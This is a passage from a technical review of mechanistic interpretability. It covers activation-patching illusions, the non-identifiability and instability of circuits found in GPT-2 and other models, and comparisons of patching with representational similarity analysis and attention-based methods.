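*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a patch can produce the desired answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Its simplest example is a network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $h_3 - 2h_2$, which equals $x$. The third number carries the input to the output. The first also varies with the input but is *disconnected*, meaning that it has no effect on the output. The second is *dormant* because it is always 0, although changing it would change the output.

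Take a source run with $x = 5$ and a destination run with $x = 1$:

| What the researcher patches | Hidden numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$, in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction $v = (1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, −2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the source and destination differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along $v$ is (2, −2, 0). Adding that part changes $h_2$ to −2, a value it never takes in a normal run. The output becomes the source's answer, even though $h_3$ hasn't changed. A researcher who looked only at the output could conclude that the network stores $x$ in the direction $v$.

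Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on IOI. They trained directions to transfer which of the two names comes first, one in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and one in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each patch lowered the logit difference, where 100% brings it to zero:

| Location | Trained direction | Direction without its disconnected part | Whole activation |
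|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches give consistent results. In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthens the original answer. The illusion can also occur without a trained MLP. When Makelov and colleagues used random weights to compute the patch's effect, they found a direction with a stronger effect than the original one.

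### The reply to the illusion argument

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the comparison in the middle column can also reject genuine directions. In the three-number network, $h_3$ transmits the input, but the direction (0, 0, 1) also has a disconnected part, because raising $h_2$ by 1 and $h_3$ by 2 leaves the output unchanged. Without that part, the patch moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the full effect, so the correct explanation would count as an illusion by that comparison.

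Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. The MLP direction reversed the model's preference in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues argue that reversals are too strict a measure for one component when several contribute to the preference. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues tested each direction on the same pair of facts they had trained it on.

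The two groups, which share Geiger as an author, disagree more about what to call an illusion than about GPT-2. Both find the position of the names in the residual stream after layer 8 but find little of it in the MLP. Wu and colleagues' objection undermines the middle column as a general test, but it doesn't explain away the −8% from patching the whole MLP. That result is still good evidence that the trained direction gives a misleading picture of what the MLP normally contributes.

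Wu and colleagues also trained directions within the heads of layer 8. No single head could transfer the position of the names. Heads 8.6 and 8.10 together succeeded less than 20% of the time, while the layer's whole attention output did so about 48% of the time. A head can be necessary and still fail a transfer test on its own, which might explain some of Quirke's null results.

### Why patching a whole head is less exposed

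The third row of the toy example shows why patching a whole component is safer. Patching $h_1$ and $h_2$ in full also copies the 0 in $h_2$, so the dormant number stays dormant. The illusion arises from combining part of the source's activation with part of the destination's. Patching a whole head inserts a vector that the head produced on another prompt, and no optimiser has searched for a direction that gives the desired answer.

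A head also has less room than an MLP for disconnected directions, which have no effect on its output. Each MLP in GPT-2 small maps 3,072 hidden values to 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions are disconnected. A head's $W_O$ maps 64 mixed values to 768, so it normally discards nothing, although some of what the head writes may not affect later components. A patch that uses an average over many prompts, as in Todd and colleagues' method, may insert a vector that the head never produces.

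The patched run still mixes activations from two prompts. For example, patching one S-Inhibition Head may make its output mark the first name as the one to avoid, while the outputs of the other three mark the second. Ordinary prompts may never put the model in that state.

### Detecting states that the model wouldn't normally reach

Grant and colleagues give an example in which such a state changes the answer for the wrong reason. The network reads four numbers and sorts them into class A or class B. The states for A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One unit in the next layer computes

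$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

which is 0 in all four states. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now chooses A, as the researcher intended. But the unit that was always silent is now at 0.5, and the two units that normally indicate A are both at 0.

Grant and colleagues measured such departures using *earth mover's distance*, the least movement needed to turn one distribution of activations into another. In a small artificial task, they trained DAS in two ways. Training it on the network's answers gave a distance of 0.032. Training it instead to bring the relevant part of each patched activation close to the average of natural activations with the same intended properties gave 0.007, with no loss of accuracy. This remedy doesn't apply to an ordinary head patch, which involves no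 training. Grant and colleagues also warn that reducing the distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

*reward-lens* builds a check into its patching code. It models each component's normal activations as a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and flags a patched activation $a$ if its *Mahalanobis distance*,

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)}$$

is above 2. It then labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if the patch's effect is at least 10% of the original difference in the model's output, and "harmless" otherwise. Both steps look doubtful. For a Gaussian with 64 dimensions, a typical sample has a distance of about 8, so the formula as written would flag nearly all of a head's ordinary outputs. The second step would then label a large effect pernicious even if it came through the model's normal mechanism.

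*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026) tests whether distance can identify misleading patches. It adds hidden pathways to four models with up to 7 billion parameters. These pathways are inactive on every test prompt, but some interventions activate them. Switching the pathways off again shows which successful interventions depended on them. On a task about gendered pronouns, distance to the nearest natural activation identified these cases with a ROC-AUC of 0.21–0.46, which is worse than chance. The misleading activations were often closer to natural ones than the genuine successes were. Mahalanobis distance had a ROC-AUC of 0.28–0.82 across the paper's two tasks.

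The paper proposes looking at later layers instead. It reruns the intervention with each later MLP neuron limited to its range in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference disappears. This test identified the misleading successes with a ROC-AUC of 0.82–1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the ROC-AUC was 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models.

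In the unmodified models, this check gives some reassurance about patching whole activations. No successful patch of a whole residual-stream vector lost more than a typical natural preference when the researchers kept later neurons within their normal range. The exceptions came mainly from searches for single directions. DAS still found some directions that worked when it was barred from using its usual choice and the main directions of variation. On subject–verb agreement, about 30% of these successes in Qwen2.5-7B relied on neurons outside their normal range, compared with none of 2,232 in Pythia-6.9B.

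The check would still miss many problems. It detected 80–94% of misleading successes when the planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when they didn't. The experiments also patched the residual stream instead of single heads. The method limits only MLP neurons at the final position, so it doesn't cover hidden pathways through later attention heads.

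## Would another careful analyst find the same heads?

Two researchers who patch the same heads on the same prompts with the same settings will get the same numbers, apart from rounding. If they choose their own prompts, metrics and cut-offs, they may get different lists of heads. The lists may differ because the estimates are noisy, which more data would fix. They may also differ because several explanations meet the researchers' criteria equally well. Statisticians call this *non-identifiability*, and more data of the same kind would not fix it.

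### Two circuits that pass the same test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Components A and B each copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and feed into an OR gate, so the model's output always equals X. To test a circuit's faithfulness, a researcher sets everything outside it to 0.

| Circuit | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, with A set to 1 | X = 0, with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
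| A and B (the whole model) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Judging by the columns for X = 0 and X = 1, the circuits "only A", "only B" and "A and B" are all perfectly faithful. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between "only A" and "only B", because A and B are interchangeable. An automated search that removes one component at a time would keep whichever of the two it tested last.

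The last two columns distinguish the circuits. Setting A to 1 when X = 0 is the same as denoising A, and it changes the whole model's output to 1. In the circuit with only B, the output stays at 0. Only the circuit with both components matches the whole model in every case. The interventions to try are obvious in this example, but in a large network the redundant pathways may differ from prompt to prompt.

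A researcher can compute the exact effect of patching one head on one prompt pair, but the further claim that the model carries out the behaviour in that head is ambiguous.

### How many explanations can fit one network?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to test every possible circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers ran each of its sub-networks alone, and 85 reproduced the full network's answers perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. The average circuit had 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

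They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. They tested the matches with interchange interventions. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network. Passing a stricter causal test therefore doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

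These counts don't carry over directly to attention heads in language models. An XOR network has only four possible inputs, so many of its sub-networks can get all four right. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

### Scores that depend on the details of ablation

Researchers can disagree even about how well a given list of heads performs. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-scored Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, which had reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. The score rose when they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads. When they also kept the token positions that Wang and colleagues had specified, which matches the description of the circuit most closely, the median score was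 well over 100%. The score fell when they patched in activations from other prompts instead of averages, and also when they ablated at every token position. Some combinations scored below 0%, which means that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

The result also depends on whether the analyst averages before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or about 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%)/2, or about 138%.

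Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers whose computations are known because other researchers compiled them from programs. One outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x". One of its connections matters only because it carries information about token positions. Zero ablation deletes that information and breaks the model, so the connection is counted as part of the circuit. Under resample ablation the connection is left out, because positions are the same in every prompt and the information survives. Miller and colleagues concluded that a set of prompts has no single best circuit until the researcher also specifies the ablation and the metric.

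### How much do circuits vary with the data?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the circuit itself changes. They first used exact patching on every connection in GPT-2 small, one prompt pair at a time. The standard deviation of a connection's effect was typically about half the mean effect. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

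Averaging over prompts removes much of this noise. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. That is enough to identify a strong connection, but whether a borderline one is included in the circuit can still depend on which prompts were sampled.

To see how often this happens, the researchers made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original one with replacement, a technique called *bootstrapping*. They searched for a circuit in each and compared the circuits using the *Jaccard index*, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits of 100 connections with 72 in common score 72/128, or 0.56. The average across three models and up to three tasks was also 0.56. Circuits were more stable when the researchers paraphrased the prompts, with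 an average of 0.80.

The search settings can matter more than the data. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, changing how the search combined scores and what it patched in reduced the overlap to 0.09. On IOI, the circuits found in this model had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so their low overlap is weak evidence about how much good circuits vary.

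Méloux and colleagues suggest reporting the average Jaccard index over at least 100 resampled datasets, with 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. They caution that instability doesn't prove non-identifiability, because some of it may come from small samples or approximation errors. The index also counts weak and strong connections equally, so it could be low even when the strong connections are stable.

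### Varying seven choices at once

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) tested 15,840 combinations of analysis choices on IOI in GPT-2 small. The combinations varied the search objective, ablation method, corrupted prompts, metric, size threshold, prompt wording and the random seed used to select prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. A circuit was found in 7,561 combinations, and in the rest no circuit met the threshold.

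A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about whether early, middle or late layers dominate and how large the circuit is. Mahale wanted to know whether such statements were reliable enough for the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires. Two randomly chosen combinations of analysis choices gave different statements 73.2% of the time. In the most common statement (41.1%), early layers dominated, and in the next most common (28.5%), late layers did. The metric was the most influential choice, but standardising it reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%.

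Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale left size out of the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the rate fell to 27.1%. Size also affects the median overlap between two circuits, which was only 4%. About 18% of all pairs combine a circuit of 10 connections with one of 10,000, and these pairs can overlap by at most 0.1%.

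The circuits did contain real information. Among circuits of equal size, statements differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits (with size still included in the statement). But the 27.5% is an average across sizes. Statements never differed at the two largest sizes, while at each smaller size they differed in between 34% and 58% of pairs.

These studies mostly measure overlap in connections rather than heads. Two circuits can contain the same heads without sharing any connections, so analysts may agree more about heads than about connections. But analysts who disagree about whether early or late layers dominate are unlikely to have found the same heads.

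### Can different circuits do the same thing?

Disagreement about structure would matter less if the circuits were interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether they were, using a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the prompt. They ran ACDC three times on each of five Pythia models with each of five token sets, which produced 75 circuits. Four of the sets covered different frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, and the fifth was a mixed control.

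The circuits differed between token-frequency bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections that ACDC found for only one band also helped with the others. The connections shared by most bands were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. The researchers concluded that ACDC picks one of many equivalent circuits and the apparent specialisation by frequency is an artefact of the search.

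To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue in the prompt determines whether to copy from the prompt or answer from memory. Ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components in six of these models, and the tests correctly found different circuits with different functions.

Mahale argues that the IOI circuits are not equivalent, because equivalent circuits would get the same prompts right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts, but circuits with the same accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on about 59.7%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

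$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} \approx \frac{0.603 - 0.597}{1 - 0.597} \approx 0.015$$

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

The two results are compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the tokens but not the method, while Mahale changed the method. Mahale's comparison also includes circuits that were right only about half the time, which can't be equivalent to circuits that do the task well. But weak circuits don't fully explain the low agreement, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even at the sizes where accuracy reached 95%. Researchers therefore can't assume that two circuits are equivalent, but they can test this by running each circuit on the other's prompts.

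### Would a random network give the same result?

In 2009, researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain with MRI. A standard analysis found regions that appeared to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability methods have a similar problem, since many find plausible explanations in networks with random weights.

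Its remedy is to run the same analysis on $B$ randomised copies of the network. If $T$ is the score for the real network and $T_b$ the score for copy $b$, then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 copies, the smallest possible $p$ is 0.048. The paper applies this test to probes. At every layer of BERT, an older language model, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the randomised copies only at the middle layers. Probes on randomised copies can do well because the word vectors already contain some of this information, and random layers don't erase it.

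A sweep over heads also involves many tests. If the effects of 144 heads were nothing but normally distributed noise, a threshold of two standard deviations would still pick out six or seven. The same test could be adapted to a sweep as follows:

1. Choose one score for the whole sweep, such as the largest absolute change in the logit difference from patching any head. The usual scaled effect is unsuitable, because a random network may give nearly the same logit difference on both prompts, and dividing by a tiny gap would inflate every effect.
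2. Make 100 copies of the model with random weights. Keeping the original word vectors would show what the attention and MLP layers learned beyond them.
3. Repeat the sweep on each copy with the same prompts and settings, and record the largest change.
4. Calculate $p$. If three copies match or exceed the real model, it is 4/101, or about 0.04.

Taking the largest change from each sweep corrects for the number of heads. In GPT-2 small, the test would require 14,400 patched runs per prompt pair.

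This test is easy to pass, because a random network can't do IOI. Randomising only one layer, or using a checkpoint from partway through training, would be a harder test. Comparing the chosen heads with random heads in the trained model, as Wessel and Huang did, instead tests whether those particular heads stand out. None of these controls establishes that the chosen heads are unique, since A and B could both pass in the example with two copies of the input.

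### What a causal claim should state

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask researchers to state the exact quantity they want to know (the *estimand*), the interventions they allow, and which explanations their evidence can't tell apart. "Head 9.9 matters for IOI" specifies none of these. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' denoising result supports a more precise claim about how much restoring this head raises the average logit difference on prompts with three unrelated names. It doesn't show that head 9.9 is the only mechanism, since other heads might also be enough.

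In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. That figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and the researchers acknowledge that papers may use these verbs only by convention.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, published in May, propose five requirements. A paper should state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim, name the strategy that supports the claim, list its assumptions in a numbered section, offer a way to test them, and explain how the conclusions would change if they failed. For activation patching, they list three assumptions:

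- The chosen components account for all the causal pathways.
- The patch doesn't activate pathways that the model normally leaves unused.
- The metric captures the behaviour in question.

None of the ten papers that Lin and Liu audited had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. They selected the papers deliberately and had one person code them, so the audit can't show how common the omission is. In an extension to 30 papers, the coders found no such sections either, but they saw only abstracts and basic details, so they couldn't tell whether a paper contained one. Researchers may also test an assumption without giving it a section. Wang and colleagues, for example, tested their circuit for completeness.

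### One behaviour, two explanations

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that individual papers can't solve the problem alone. In June they proposed a shared platform for replications, criticisms and negative results, with guidelines that researchers revise over time and a record of the evidence behind each claim. One draft guideline is to repeat activation patching with several kinds of prompts and track how the results change.

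Their main example concerns small networks, without attention heads, that learn to combine permutations. Given two ways of rearranging five objects, each network outputs the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues had concluded that the networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply them. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same problem in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and concluded that the networks use classes of rearrangements called cosets. For example, one coset contains every rearrangement that moves the first object to third place.

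Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the matrices rearrange a fixed set of vectors, a structure that both papers had missed and that connects their explanations. They then turned the explanations into programs that compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a given network. Testing all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements would give the exact accuracy without any understanding of the network. A good explanation should guarantee nearly the same accuracy with less computation.

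The program based on the new explanation ran three times as fast as testing every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. A shared platform might have revealed the conflict sooner, but resolving it took a new analysis and a stricter test. The new explanation is incomplete, or at least harder to verify, for the networks without a strong guarantee.

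### Does an explanation have to be unique?

A pragmatic reply is that an explanation only has to be useful for prediction or control. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, noting that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Joshi and colleagues object that success on the tested prompts carries over to new ones only if the evidence rules out explanations that would fail on the new ones. Unlike the two formulations of mechanics, two circuits that match on one set of prompts may differ on another.

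How much uniqueness matters also depends on what the explanation is used for. In the model with two copies of the input, setting either A or B to 1 makes the output 1, so an explanation that mentions only one of them is enough for that purpose. Turning the output off when X = 1 requires setting both to 0, so a researcher who believed that A was the whole circuit would set only A to 0 and see no change. An incomplete list of heads can therefore be good enough for steering a model towards an answer, but not for removing a behaviour or for claiming that the model can no longer produce it.

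## Do other methods pick out the same heads?

Researchers can also rank a model's heads without patching them, by what each head's output represents, where it attends, or how much its weights contribute to a capability. These rankings mostly disagree about which heads belong at the top, so they give one another little support. Either some of them are misleading or they measure different things.

### Scoring heads by what they represent

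*Representational similarity analysis*, or RSA, comes from neuroscience. The researcher saves a head's output $v_i$ on each prompt $i$ and computes how similar the outputs are for every pair of prompts:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i \rVert\, \lVert v_j \rVert}$$

This cosine similarity is 1 if two outputs point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A second matrix, $D$, has a 1 for every pair of prompts that share the property of interest and a 0 for every other pair. The head's score is the rank correlation between the two matrices, counting each pair once:

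$$\text{RSA}_h = \rho\big(S^h_{ij},\, D_{ij}\big), \qquad i > j$$

Suppose there are four prompts, which ask for either an antonym or a category, in either an open-ended or a multiple-choice format. Each cell below gives an invented similarity for head A, then for head B:

| | Antonym, open-ended | Antonym, multiple choice | Category, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Antonym, multiple choice** | 0.8 / 0.3 | | |
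| **Category, open-ended** | 0.3 / 0.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | |
| **Category, multiple choice** | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.7 / 0.2 |

Head A's outputs are most alike when the prompts share a concept, and head B's when they share a format. If $D$ marks pairs with the same concept, head A scores 0.83 and head B scores 0. The highest possible score for these six pairs is 0.83 when no similarities are tied. The calculation doesn't involve the model's answers, so a head could score well even if nothing later in the model uses its output.

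### Two rankings with different heads at the top

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, looked for heads in Llama 3.1 that represent a relation such as "antonym" in the same way however the prompt presents it. They first tried patching. When they added French and multiple-choice prompts to the English ones, 89% of the top 100 heads stayed the same. Many heads with high representational similarity analysis (RSA) scores for concepts had low patching scores. The researchers concluded that patching can find causal components but not latent ones, and that the latent information plays only a small role in predicting the next token.

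The same three researchers made a larger comparison in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, published in February 2026. They used seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plurals. Each concept appeared in three formats, which were open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice in English. With 50 prompts for each combination, they had 1,050 prompts. They ranked the heads of four models by RSA and by patching, and counted how many heads appeared at the top of both lists:

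| Model | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 | Expected by chance in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 2.0 |

The two scores rank almost entirely different heads highest. They are still related, because their top 100 lists share roughly three to seven times as many heads as two random lists would.

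Patching within a single format might favour heads that are specific to that format. To check, the researchers patched Llama-3.1-70B between formats in six ways, for example from open-ended English prompts into French ones. In each test, the five strongest heads included one to four of the original top five and none of the top five concept heads. The two tests that patched into multiple-choice prompts are weak evidence, because even the strongest head raised the right answer's probability by only 0.01 or 0.02.

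The heads that patching selects matter in every prompt format, but their outputs differ between formats. For a given concept, the sum of their outputs on open-ended prompts is nearly at right angles to the sum on multiple-choice prompts. The same was true of the three heads that ranked in the top ten in each of the three formats separately.

### Steering with each set of heads

The researchers summed the outputs of the top RSA heads to make *concept vectors*, just as function vectors combine the outputs of the top patching heads. They then tested whether adding each vector to the residual stream could change the model's behavior.

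The test prompts mixed examples of two tasks, such as giving an antonym and translating into French, and ended with a new word. For "salty", Llama-3.1-70B gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" only 2%. The researchers tried to steer it towards the antonym using vectors from antonym prompts in each format. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points:

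| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended, French | "su" (+31) and "dou" (+27), which begin French words for "sweet" | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice, English | An opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

Function vectors had a larger effect than concept vectors when the two formats matched. When the formats differed, function vectors also carried over the language or layout of the prompts they came from. The concept vector favoured "sweet" each time. Across all concepts and models, the effects of concept vectors were smaller on average but more consistent.

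Another test used prompts that mixed Spanish antonyms with translations from Spanish into English. Concept vectors from English antonym prompts made the model favour the Spanish antonym over the English one. The vectors therefore seem to strengthen the instruction to give an opposite, while the prompt determines the language.

### Removing the heads

In a September 2026 study, Pinier and colleagues removed both kinds of heads. They tested 17 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on completing patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next letter is B. They scored every head by patching (using gradient estimates in all but one model), by RSA for the abstract pattern, and by its resemblance to human brain activity.

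The brain data came from people who solved the same kind of puzzle while researchers recorded their eye movements and EEG, the electrical activity measured at the scalp. For each of eight patterns, the researchers averaged the signal from 17 frontal electrodes over the 600 milliseconds after a person's gaze landed on a symbol. They measured how much these signals differed between each pair of patterns. A head's brain score is the rank correlation between these 28 differences and the corresponding differences between the head's outputs. This is a form of RSA with brain data in place of $D$.

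The researchers then set heads to zero in the order of each ranking. They compared the resulting accuracy with the average after removing five random sets of the same size:

| Ranking | Largest extra loss of accuracy (percentage points) | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| Concept RSA | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Brain similarity | 12.8 | 24.5% |

Over the first 30% of heads removed, following the patching or concept ranking did more damage than random removal in all 17 models, and following the brain ranking did so in 15. Brain scores were almost unrelated to patching scores, with an average correlation of 0.017. Their correlation with concept scores ranged from −0.20 to 0.33, and was positive in the Llama models and negative in the instruction-tuned Qwen models.

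The patching ranking does best here, as we would expect, because it selects heads for their effect on the right answer, and removing heads measures the same kind of effect. Some of the damage also seems to extend beyond the pattern task. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 800 heads that patching ranked highest lowered accuracy on four-option questions from 71.5% to zero. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model had presumably stopped choosing among the options.

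The brain result comes from one frontal signal, averaged over participants, on eight patterns. Another brain region or type of recording might pick out different heads.

### Does the concept information do any work?

Steering and removal both provide evidence against the 2025 conclusion that concept information plays only a small role, but neither is conclusive. If later layers ignored this information, steering, which adds more of it, would have no effect. But in the 2026 experiments the researchers multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15 before adding them. The steering results therefore show that later layers can respond to a much stronger signal than they normally receive, but not that they rely on the signal at its normal strength.

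The removal result has a different weakness, which is that some of the damage may come from heads that score highly in both rankings. Removing concept heads did the most damage when 19.5% of all heads were removed, or about 1,000 heads in Llama-3.1-70B, and the two rankings share more heads than chance would predict once the lists get long. Removing only the concept heads with low patching scores would show how much of the damage occurs without the shared heads.

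Opiełka and colleagues also found that concept vectors sometimes matched the right concept on prompts that the model got wrong. Later layers may not have used the information, or the model may have recognised the task but output the wrong word, for instance because several antonyms were acceptable.

The patching procedure may explain the low scores. It restores one head at a time in a prompt whose examples no longer demonstrate any task, so it would miss a concept head that affects the output only in combination with other signals. The steering results fit this explanation, since concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples but worked when the examples demonstrated the concept alongside a competing one. The evidence supports the claim that restoring a single concept head isn't enough to start the task, but not the broader claim that patching can't find latent components.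 Corrupting these heads on intact prompts, individually and in groups, would be a better test of whether the model needs them.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* suggests that concept heads might detect the task while function-vector heads carry it out, or that concept heads might be a backup the model doesn't normally need. Removing a pure backup from an intact model should do little harm, so the losses Pinier and colleagues measured favour the first explanation, unless those losses came from removing heads that are on both lists.

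### Induction heads and function-vector heads

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* shows how much shared heads can matter. Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had proposed each type as the main mechanism of in-context learning.

The function-vector score comes from patching, while the induction score depends only on attention, which the researchers measured on repeated sequences of random tokens.

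In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score had no heads in common. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. Low overlap is weak evidence of a difference in the smallest models, because 2% of GPT-2 small's heads is only about three. The two scores were also correlated. Function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

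Removing the top induction heads reduced accuracy on in-context tasks more than removing random heads did. A second version of the experiment spared any induction head that was also in the top 2% by function-vector score. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy only about as much as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads that weren't also top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. Most of the apparent effect of induction heads in these models therefore came from heads that scored highly on both measures.

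The choice of metric also explains part of the disagreement with earlier work. Some researchers measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew. Predicting later tokens better than earlier ones and inferring a task from ten examples are evidently different abilities that depend on different heads.

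Checkpoints from training suggest why the scores are correlated. In the Pythia models, strong induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads started with high induction scores that later declined, while no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction may help heads develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider whether these heads do both jobs and only their attention becomes more varied. That would make it harder to explain why removing function-vector heads with low induction scores does so much damage.

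### Is attention an explanation?

Attention weights are easy to plot and interpret, and researchers often used them to explain which words a model had relied on. In 2019, two groups tested whether the weights support such explanations, using text classifiers that predate most of today's language models. Most of these classifiers had either a single attention layer or two, one for words and one for sentences. Many used recurrent networks, which read text in sequence.

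Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared each word's attention weight with how sensitive the prediction was to that word. On film reviews, the average rank correlation was 0.37 for a recurrent network and about 0.65 for a simpler model that processed each word separately. This difference makes sense because a recurrent network's vector for one word also contains information about the words around it. They also searched for different weights that would leave the prediction the same. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", while an alternative set highlighted "was" and gave practically the same prediction.

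Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed items by setting their attention weights to zero and rescaling the rest, then checked whether the classification changed. Removing the item with the highest weight usually had a larger effect than removing a random one. But with their main model, removing either one left the classification unchanged in 84–90% of cases, depending on the dataset. They then removed items one by one, from highest attention weight to lowest, until the classification changed. When they ranked the items by gradient instead, the classification often changed after fewer removals.

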